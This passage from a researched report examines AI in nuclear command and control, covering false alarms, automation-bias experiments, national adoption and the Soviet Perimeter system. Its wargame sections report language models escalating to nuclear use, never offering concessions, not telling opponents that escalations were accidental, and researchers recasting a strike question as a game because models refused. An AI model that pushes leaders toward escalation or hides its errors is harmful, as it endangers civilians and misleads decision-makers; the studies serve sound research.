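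Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI system that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 tape for a real attack. A realistic tape contains the same data that a real attack would produce, so recognising the error required someone who could look beyond that data. This argument is convincing if the AI received its data from the same computer as the officers' screens. But the officers found the error by checking the sensors, and a program with its own link to the satellites and radars could have done the same.

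Software would have had more trouble recognising the 1983 alarm as false. Petrov's best reason for doubting it was how he expected the United States to behave in a war, which no sensor measures. A modern network could learn to recognise reflected sunlight because engineers now know about the problem, but the next false alarm may have a cause nobody has thought of.

### Why training data on nuclear attack do not exist

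Nobody has launched a nuclear missile attack, so neural networks have no recordings of one to learn from. Warning sensors have recorded many missile tests and space launches, and Agahi suggests that software could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles. A match would show what type of missile had taken off, but not whether the launch was a test or the start of a war. The records also contain no example of hundreds of missiles rising together amid jamming and cyberattacks.

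Engineers can simulate an attack, but the simulation will contain only what they expect an enemy to do. A network trained on simulations would also be especially likely to treat something like the 1979 tape as real, because that tape was a simulated attack.

Serious false alarms are rare, and engineers usually fix the cause of each one, so past cases are a poor guide to future ones. This makes reliability very hard to prove. To show that a system wrongly flags fewer than one in 100,000 harmless events, engineers would need to test it on about 300,000 such events without a false alarm. At ten events a day, that would take about 82 years. Replaying old recordings would be faster, but they would not include new missiles or the faults of a new satellite.

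The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports on a workshop of 30 specialists from government, universities and think tanks. It concludes that AI is riskiest where the stakes are high, real data are scarce and people have little chance to check the results. Judging a missile warning in a crisis meets all three conditions.

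### Experiments on automation bias

The safeguards in nuclear command rely on people to question the software's output. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people follow advice from software by surveying 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each one, and part of the picture was hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether the advice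 was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. After adjusting for other differences, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of switching. The chance peaked at 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. This resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

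These percentages include both good and bad changes of mind. The average participant got only about half of the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to accept advice from a well-tested system. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who relies on AI than of how often that reliance is a mistake.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first survey. The cadets switched in 6.5 per cent of cases and the public in 11.6 per cent. (The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14 and 23 per cent, but a similar gap.) The cadets also switched almost twice as often when the adviser was thoroughly tested, while testing made little difference to how often the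 public switched. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the public followed wrong advice from the AI in 9 per cent of trials.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and lessons about AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. Another possible reason is that the cadets were better at the task and so needed less advice. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public.

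Neither experiment is much like a shift at a warning centre. The participants knew that advice was coming and that mistakes would harm nobody, while a warning officer may see a system work properly for years before its first serious error. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more errors of this kind when the automation is consistently accurate, so making warning software more accurate could make its users less careful.

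Military accidents have involved both too much trust in automation and too little. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people, partly because standard practice was to rely on the automated settings. In 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Hays cites the case as a warning about automation that leaves too little time to think. But according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected the result under extreme stress.

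### Arguments for using AI

The first benefit supporters expect from AI is better detection. Agahi suggests that AI could also reveal faulty equipment, which has caused several false alarms, by noticing unusual patterns in sensor readings. It might have flagged the strange numbers in 1980, but a simple automatic check for errors in the messages could probably have caught that fault too, without machine learning. The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing AI with simpler alternatives like this before adopting it.

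Another hope is that AI will give leaders more time to decide. Hays thinks that clearer warning data could allow longer discussions among more people. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop feared the opposite, that faster analysis would encourage leaders to decide faster. They also pointed out other ways to gain time. Herbert Lin gives the example of scrapping silo-based missiles, which would remove the pressure to fire them before they are destroyed. This would make a false alarm much less dangerous, but the US would give up a large part of its nuclear force.

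Maintenance is the least controversial use. Software trained on past failures can predict when a part is likely to break, so that technicians replace it in time. If the prediction is wrong, they may waste a part or take a missile out of service for a while. Maintenance meets all the conditions under which Lin considers AI less risky: people have time to review its output, they have clear standards for judging it, and they can isolate the system if it fails.

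Cyber defence is harder to judge because an AI program that guards a command network, like other automated defences, could disconnect the wrong machine. In a crisis, cutting off a command post might do as much harm as a real intruder. Commanders could let the program raise alerts freely but require a person to approve any disconnection.

### Arguments against using AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who once led Project Maven, thinks automated launch is a well-understood danger and relatively easy to prohibit, although he expects no formal international agreement on it soon. He worries more that AI will give leaders false confidence in the information they use to decide.

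Errors could pass from one AI system to the next. Suppose a report goes through five AI tools, and each has a 2 per cent chance of introducing a serious mistake. The chance that the final version contains at least one is about 10 per cent. The reader sees a single conclusion and may not know that five programs contributed to it.

Shanahan also says these programs may lie outside the nuclear system. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 systems for nuclear command, and many ordinary intelligence and weapons networks feed into them. If two agencies used the same language model to summarise the same intercepted message, a president could receive the same mistake twice and take it for confirmation. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would help with this problem only if each agency knew which tools its own sources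 had used.

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop added that staff whose skills have faded because they rely on automation might panic when it fails. They knew of no agreed US guidance or measures for deciding where AI belongs in nuclear command. They also warned that rivals may assume the worst about each other, for instance that the other side has connected its warning sensors to an automatic launch system.

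In a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, Mishra and Reiner expect the use of AI in nuclear command to keep growing. But they note that the narrow programs in use today can't understand the wider context of their work and often need retraining when conditions change. A war would change conditions suddenly and leave no time for retraining.

Most of these objections are based on possible failures rather than past ones. Secrecy may hide past failures, and it also makes the benefits hard to confirm. The objections are strongest for warning and decision support, and weakest for maintenance.

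### How far the United States, China and Russia have gone

Specialists disagree about whether AI is already part of nuclear command, largely because they define AI differently. In September 2025 Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. The Federation of American Scientists workshop, held seven months earlier, found that AI was already in parts of these systems, mainly early warning and signals processing. The workshop counted older rule-based software as AI, while Shanahan seems to mean newer systems that learn from data.

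American officials have become more open about their plans. Mishra and Reiner note that the 2018 US nuclear policy review did not mention AI. By 2025 the general in charge of US nuclear forces was telling Congress that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Mishra and Reiner conclude that AI integration is gaining momentum.

By contrast, Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear projects continued, such as AI to protect command networks from cyberattack. One obstacle is that much of the US system is too old to run current AI.

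Related work is moving faster. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) asked companies for AI to reduce confusion in missile defence (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). DIU's notice, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, calls for software that combines radar, satellite images and classified reports and displays new data within five seconds. The software should also give confidence scores and record where each piece of data came from, which would help users check the results. Its alerts should work with a human in the loop, a human on the loop or no human at all. The notice doesn't mention nuclear command, but a system that tracks missile threats could easily influence it in the indirect way that Shanahan describes.

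China publishes far less. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a SIPRI study, draws on official documents and technical, media and industry reports. In a nuclear war, orders would probably go from the Central Military Commission, China's top military body, straight to the launch units. China is thought to be building a layered warning network that includes satellites and long-range radars. Saalman lists radars and other early-warning equipment among the systems in which China uses AI. Public sources do not show how much Chinese officers rely on the AI's output.

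Chinese experts are divided in much the same way as Western ones. A scholar at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and reduce the risk of misjudgement. A former head of a Chinese research centre on internet governance warned that leaders might doubt the conclusions of an opaque system in an emergency.

Russia is the hardest of the three to assess. It inherited Perimeter, a partly automated Soviet system for ordering retaliation, but it has said little about modern AI in its nuclear forces. Its nuclear-armed underwater drone, Poseidon, would have to navigate long distances by itself, and Russia has not explained how the software works. For part of 2014 and 2015, Russia had no working early-warning satellites and depended on ground radars, which detect missiles later. AI might have extracted more from the radar data, but officers would have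 had no other kind of sensor to check the results against.

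## What language models advise in simulated nuclear crises

Even without authority to launch nuclear weapons, a language model could influence a decision to use them if planners used it to write the president's options or to predict how the enemy would respond to each one. If the model never suggested concessions, for example, the president's list of options might not include any. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis and amplify their blind spots.

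Researchers mostly study what language models advise in nuclear crises through wargames, in which players make decisions for opposing sides. In the best-known study, almost every game reached the level that the researcher counted as nuclear use, while in another, models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of their answers. Much of this difference seems to come from how the researchers set up the task.

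### The first experiments

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each game, one model played eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Every day, each country picked from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. Each game started with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis.

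All five models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. They tended to start arms races, and a few games ended in nuclear use. GPT-4-Base was the worst. It was the only model trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it further.

These games had no human players, so it was unclear whether people would have done any better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the decisions of 107 national security experts with those of models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed but differed significantly in some respects, and the models could be more aggressive. The game had no nuclear options, so it doesn't show how experts and models would differ on nuclear use.

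Elbaum and Panter (*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025) repeated part of Rivera's experiment to see whether users could make a model escalate less. They ran ten games per setting on a small model with little safety training. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear actions, which had occurred about six times in the ten original games.

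These fixes are easy to make, but the experiment didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so we don't know whether the calmer advice was also better. If fewer than 50 extra words can make a model's advice so much calmer, a careless or hawkish user could presumably make it more aggressive.

### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, has since run a much more detailed simulation. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

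On every turn, each model went through three phases:

1. It assessed the situation, including how far it could trust the opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do (the signal) and then chose what it would actually do (the action).

The models could bluff by signalling one action and taking another. Both sides moved at the same time, without seeing the other's choice for that turn.

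The actions came from an escalation ladder with 30 steps. Eight were concessions, from symbolic gestures to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Another 11 ranged from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war, and the last ten were nuclear. Payne gave each step a score between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only written descriptions.

Payne also simulated accidents. Whenever a model chose one of the ten nuclear steps, even just an announcement that it was considering nuclear weapons, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of raising the action by one to three steps. The program told only the side that had the accident that it was unintended.

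The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels of the ladder. Tactical weapons are those used against military targets in the fighting, and strategic threats are mainly threats against cities.

| Model | Nuclear signal or higher | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
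| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne counted tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games and strategic threats in 76 per cent. Both sides also made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), reports the signalling figure.

Three games reached all-out nuclear war. In one, Gemini chose it deliberately on the fourth turn, having been told that the opponent was about to strike. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly lower level of escalation, and an accident raised it to all-out war.

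Opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear moves. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. The most conciliatory action any model took was to return to the starting positions, which made up about 7 per cent of moves.

The models also never told an opponent that an escalation had been an accident, although Payne had prompted them to consider doing so. Opponents generally interpreted these accidents as deliberate aggression.

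### How deadlines changed the games

Nine of the games had no deadline and could last up to 40 turns. The other 12 ended after 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at that point won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of its six with a deadline.

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually stayed restrained, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate against it. In a typical game, it went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it typically escalated to a strategic threat or a final warning. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, for example, GPT-5.2 wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

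Payne suspects that RLHF taught GPT-5.2 to avoid violence unless the alternative was certain defeat, but cannot prove this without knowing how OpenAI trained the model. If Payne is right, a safety test without a deadline could miss how the model behaves under one, which matters most because leaders might have only minutes to make a real nuclear decision.

There is some evidence for a deadline effect, but it is limited. GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games and lost six, including all four open-ended ones. If the losses had fallen at random across the 12 games, it would have lost all four only about 3 per cent of the time. But the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, such as including the most extreme stakes, among them the survival of the regime. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. However, GPT-5.2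 also held back in early runs of the first-strike scenario that had no enforced deadline, which supports Payne's explanation.

### How the rules and prompts favoured escalation

After each turn, the side that had escalated more gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points won the game outright. A side that made a concession therefore usually lost territory, and neither side gained anything by avoiding war. The models couldn't see the numbers behind the escalation ladder, but after every turn they could see which side had gained. These rules make it much less surprising that the models never made concessions.

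Another rule rewarded nuclear use more directly. Strategic threats earned much less territory until one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon. Payne wanted the rule to reflect the idea that threats become credible through action, but it made the first nuclear strike more valuable.

The prompts also raised the stakes. The mineral contest was "winner takes all", and the prompt for the first-strike scenario included the words "success requires decisive nuclear action", which is close to an instruction. But the prompts don't fully explain the models' behaviour. In one game of the first-strike scenario, Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions, because it had only moderate confidence in the intelligence about an attack. Payne responds similarly to the worry that the Cold War setting steered the models, arguing that the same prompts produced very different behaviour in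 each of them.

The 95 per cent figure for nuclear use is probably too high as well. Payne counted any action that scored at least 450, the score for a tactical strike, as nuclear use, but two of the actions above that level are threats rather than attacks. Payne notes three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those cases came from three separate games, and nobody later used a nuclear weapon in any of them, the true figure would be 81 per cent.

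Accidents inflate the count further. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post about the study, objects that accidents could only make an action more aggressive, and that Payne included them in each model's totals. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games. The post also points out that even the most aggressive model reached tactical use or higher in at most 11 per cent of its moves. That is a useful correction to the headlines, although a single nuclear strike would transform a real war.

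### Studies that found more restraint

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study for CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, tested eight language models on 76 crisis scenarios. For each scenario, the models recommended one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. They answered a single question about each scenario rather than trying to win a game.

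Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. Without human answers for comparison, it is hard to say whether 22 per cent is high.

The answers were also unstable. When the team asked each question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for, on average, only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once would not know that the model might answer differently the next time. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) therefore recommends repeating each question and shuffling the order of the options.

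Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, also expected escalation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes their game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The models set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. At first they found ways to avoid war, even after the analysts gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear only after the analysts told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

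League and Dawson suspect that the escalation comes more from a game's goals than from the models. They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in its goals and in allowing a free choice of moves. They propose running one model a few hundred times, varying these two features separately.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes the models' escalation to their training texts instead. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve, and much less about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons to make their threats deter, while officials express doubts in private. Both explanations could be right, since a model may learn how to escalate from these texts and do it mainly when its goal seems to require it.

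### One model, opposite answers

A simpler game shows how much a model's advice depends on the task. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision in the last round of a contest for resources. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. Touchent told the models that the country's leaders expected to win, but didn't mention civilians or ethics. The table shows how often four of the models launched in 30 runs.

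| Model | Losing | Level | Winning | Winning, prompt in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

GPT-5.2 launched in every English run, even when it would have won without launching. Yet it almost never recommended nuclear use in Jensen's test, and it was the most restrained player in Payne's open-ended games. These results are easier to reconcile if GPT-5.2 responds strongly to a goal of winning and a last chance to do so. They make it hard to call the model either hawkish or dovish.

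The effect of Japanese came mostly from the language the model reasoned in. With an English prompt, Sonnet's launch rate fell from 93 to 37 per cent when Touchent told it to reason in Japanese instead of English. Testing only in English could therefore misrepresent how a model would advise a government that works in another language.

Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. An official who asked directly might also get a refusal. But a planner is more likely to ask a model to rank options or summarise the enemy's likely responses, and a military might use a version that refuses less. A model's behaviour in a game is weak evidence of what it would advise in these situations.

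### Payne's defence of simulation

In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), an essay about the study, Payne argues that deception and sensitivity to context matter wherever people rely on AI for serious decisions. Payne doesn't claim that anyone wants models to make nuclear decisions, but told Axios that strategists already use them for decision support and will do so more as the models improve (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

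Payne also thinks simulations can improve theories of nuclear strategy. The Cold War strategists Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn developed influential ideas without any nuclear wars to study, and models can play thousands of games at little cost. But Payne says researchers must first find out where the models reason like people and where they don't. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few to establish all the findings firmly and that newer models may behave differently.

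Panda and Reddie object that wargames are meant to study human judgement, so games between models produce data only about models. League and Dawson reply that people and AI may make future decisions together, in which case the models are worth studying too. That seems right, but it calls for an experiment that measures how much a model's advice changes an official's choice, which none of these studies did. The size of that effect depends partly on automation bias.

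### Could a model predict an enemy's response?

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, wants the Pentagon to use models to help planners judge how far they can push a nuclear-armed enemy. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) argues that planners need to know this, and that a model could help if they gave it profiles of the enemy's leaders, their aims and the forces on each side. He opposes giving AI any authority over nuclear use.

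Peters gives the example of an American conventional attack on a Chinese naval base on Hainan. The model might estimate a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these figures as one input among several. Peters writes that it would be irresponsible not to use models if they can predict an enemy better than people can.

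It is hard to find out whether they can. Planners could run the simulation 1,000 times and get conventional attacks in 68 per cent of runs, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. But that margin measures only the model's consistency. If the model is wrong about Chinese leaders, it will make the same mistake in every run.

Planners would have to compare many forecasts with real events instead. In Peters's example, the total chance of a nuclear response is 12 per cent. Planners would need roughly 200 comparable crises to tell a true risk of 12 per cent from one of 6 per cent, and there has never been a crisis in which the United States attacked a major Chinese base.

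Researchers can at least test models on lesser crises. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models' choices with how governments behaved in territorial disputes from 1945 to 2015. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gives models the same briefings and options as people in training exercises. A weakness of historical tests is that a model may simply reproduce events from its training data. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the state of the game. Crises that began after a model's training data ends would be a fairer test, preferably with forecasts from human experts for comparison.

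The evidence on how well models predict an opponent's next move is mixed. In Payne's games, Claude's forecast was within 50 points on the ladder about two-thirds of the time. But the models made some of their worst errors just before GPT-5.2 escalated at a deadline, because its earlier restraint had led them to forecast more of the same. They were also predicting other models, which may be easier than predicting people.

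A model may also play one country differently from another for no good strategic reason. For *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, an informal test, Fitoussi (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether to destroy an enemy missile battery when the strike would also kill civilians. The model chose to strike in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States against China, but never when the countries were swapped and the rest of the text was unchanged. Planners who used this model to play China might badly underestimate the risk of retaliation. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the pattern in Fitoussi's main test, so planners would need to check each model separately.

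Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame run with language models should inform plans or policy without a safety case, a documented safety argument that outsiders can audit. Matlin is especially concerned about games in which a model both chooses the moves and decides their consequences, because an error in deciding the consequences can escalate the crisis for everyone.

A less ambitious use would avoid some of these problems. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes simulating conflicts such as a war over Taiwan in 2030 hundreds of times to explore possible paths rather than predict the most likely one. If a run reveals a route to nuclear war that planners had missed, they can judge whether it is plausible. But they would also have to look for paths that the model leaves out. If it behaved like the models in Payne's games,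 these would include every path where one side makes a concession.

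## Pressure to strike first and automatic retaliation

Leaders in a nuclear crisis have to decide whether to attack or wait. Waiting may let the crisis pass, or it may let the enemy attack first. Better surveillance and faster weapons change the risks of each choice.

### A simple model of striking first

Suppose a state expects to lose A if it strikes first and B if the enemy does, and nothing if neither attacks. If its leaders put the chance of an enemy attack at p, waiting costs p × B on average. On this arithmetic alone, striking first is better when:

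p > A ÷ B

For example, an enemy might have 100 missiles, each of which does the state one unit of damage if it lands. A first strike that destroys 40 leaves 60 to land in reply, so A is 60. If the enemy strikes first, it holds some missiles in reserve, and the state's surviving weapons can destroy 20 of these, so B is 80. The threshold is then 60 ÷ 80, or 75 per cent.

Better detection reduces the damage a state expects to suffer if it strikes first. If new sensors and software let it destroy 70 of an enemy's 100 missiles instead of 40, only 30 land in retaliation instead of 60. Exposure of the state's own launchers increases the damage it expects if it waits, because an enemy that destroys them all can then fire its whole reserve without fear of retaliation.

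| | Some of the state's weapons would survive (B = 80) | None would survive (B = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| State can destroy 40 enemy missiles (A = 60) | 75% | 60% |
| State can destroy 70 enemy missiles (A = 30) | 38% | 30% |

In this example, most of the fall from 75 to 30 per cent comes from the state's own improved ability to find enemy missiles. A government that buys better tracking to feel safer also gives itself a stronger reason to attack early. The enemy can make the same calculation and, as Jervis argued, may be tempted to attack early too, which raises p.

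The model leaves out a great deal. Leaders don't know A, B or p, and in a crisis their estimates of p might range from 5 to 50 per cent. The model counts only the state's own losses and leaves out morality. A leader who attacks because the risk is 30 per cent has a 70 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that the enemy was not about to start. Leaders can also usually wait an hour, gather more information, call the other side or offer a concession. The model is therefore useful for showing what increases or reduces the pressure to strike first, but not for predicting what a government would do.

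### Believing in the enemy's AI

A and B are estimates, so beliefs about AI can matter as much as its real performance. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes a typical life cycle for new military technology, in which people overestimate it at first and may trust it too little later, once it has improved.

Overconfidence early in this cycle could mislead both sides. If leaders believe their tracking software has located 70 of the enemy's missiles when it has located only 40, they will think their threshold for striking first is 38 per cent when it is 75, and if they strike, twice as many missiles as they expect will land on them. The other side may wrongly believe that its well-hidden launchers are exposed, as Geist and Lohn feared.

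Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that such mistakes are hard to correct because nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent AI. But they add that a groundless fear of a first strike might still make states quick to attack in a crisis.

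Horowitz notes that if AI makes conventional war much faster, leaders may fear losing before they have time to think about their nuclear weapons. This could push them towards launch on warning or delegating authority in advance. But Horowitz adds that nuclear plans already assume a conventional war is going badly, so a fast defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence.

The argument is stronger where conventional and nuclear forces share command posts. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026), Christopher Ford, a former US arms control official, worries that software that plans a conventional campaign as efficiently as possible might recommend destroying a headquarters that also controls nuclear missiles. The enemy might then conclude that it must use those missiles or lose them. Ford considers this a bigger danger than AI inside nuclear command itself. Attacks of this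 kind may already have happened without AI causing them. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan. That war ended without nuclear use.

### What an exposed state can do

A state that thinks a rival can find its nuclear forces has several possible responses, and each carries a risk.

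| Response | Benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Build more warheads and launchers | More of them survive an attack | The rival sees a larger force that could strike first, and builds more too |
| Disperse launchers and submarines | The enemy has more places to search | In a crisis, dispersal looks like preparation for war |
| Adopt launch on warning | Missiles leave before the attack lands | A false alarm could start a war |
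| Delegate authority to commanders | Killing the leaders no longer prevents retaliation | More people are able to start a nuclear war |
| Put nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft or submarines | They can stay away from their bases for months | Nobody is on board to notice a mistake |

In the model's most exposed case, A is 30, B is 100 and the threshold is 30 per cent. If the state could launch on warning, in time to destroy 30 missiles the enemy held in reserve, B would fall to 70 and the threshold would rise to 43 per cent. Launch on warning would therefore make the state less tempted to strike first, but the state would have to trust its warning system completely.

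According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons in some circumstances. The risk of misuse grows with the number of people who hold that authority. If 20 commanders each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of misusing it in a crisis, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 2 per cent.

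The newest option is to carry nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. Horowitz thinks these could reassure a state with few nuclear weapons, but he expects most governments to reject them because they would give governments less control. In 2016, the general in charge of American bombers said he liked "the man in the loop" when discussing the B-21, a bomber then in development.

Dispersal seems the least dangerous of these responses, since it doesn't require anyone to decide faster. Its main drawback is that it sends a signal, but a state can reduce that signal by keeping some launchers or submarines dispersed at all times. More generally, Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after an attack, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that lead to escalation at machine speed. This is plausible, but Horowitz acknowledges there is little evidence to test it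 because nuclear uses of AI are so new.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union went further than any other state in automating retaliation. Its leaders feared that an American attack would kill them before they could give an order. In the 1980s they built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, to make sure that their surviving missiles could still be launched. The best-known account, which draws on Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, and ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, has four steps:

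1. Officials switched the system on during a crisis.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors searched for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they found one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership.
4. If it could not, it gave launch authority to a lower-ranking officer on duty in a protected bunker.

Special rockets would then have radioed the launch order to the surviving forces. In this account, the system automatically detected explosions, checked communications and transferred authority, but people still had to switch it on and make the final decision to launch.

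Other accounts describe more automation. Ford writes that Perimeter's "robot brain" was apparently designed to launch the whole remaining arsenal. Horowitz notes that specialists disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. According to *Dead Hand System*, an entry on the radio hobbyists' wiki HFUnderground and so a weak source, the system shut down if communications still worked and no further explosions followed for 15 minutes to an hour. Perimeter is probably still in service. A former commander of Russia's missile forces has said that it works and that Russia has improved it.

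Perimeter's one real advantage over launch on warning was that it waited for nuclear explosions. Sunlight on clouds caused the 1983 false alarm, but it could not have produced the ground shaking or radiation that Perimeter checked for. Leaders who trusted Perimeter could therefore wait when a warning was unclear. In the model, Perimeter would have reduced p, because an enemy could no longer hope to escape retaliation by killing the leadership. It would have left B, the damage from an enemy attack, unchanged.

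But the system could have gone wrong in a limited war. If one nuclear weapon had exploded on Soviet territory while conventional bombing or sabotage had cut the links to Moscow, the system would have treated the leaders as dead. The decision to retaliate would then have fallen to an officer in a bunker who knew very little about what was happening outside.

A secret system can't deter anyone. While Perimeter was secret, it could reassure Soviet leaders but not influence American plans. According to *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019), after learning of Perimeter, the United States signalled through its nuclear doctrine that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly.

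### Should the United States build one?

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, American specialists in nuclear deterrence, want the United States to consider its own "dead hand", a system for automatic retaliation. They argue that new weapons leave too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at about five times the speed of sound, might hit its target six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive without warning.

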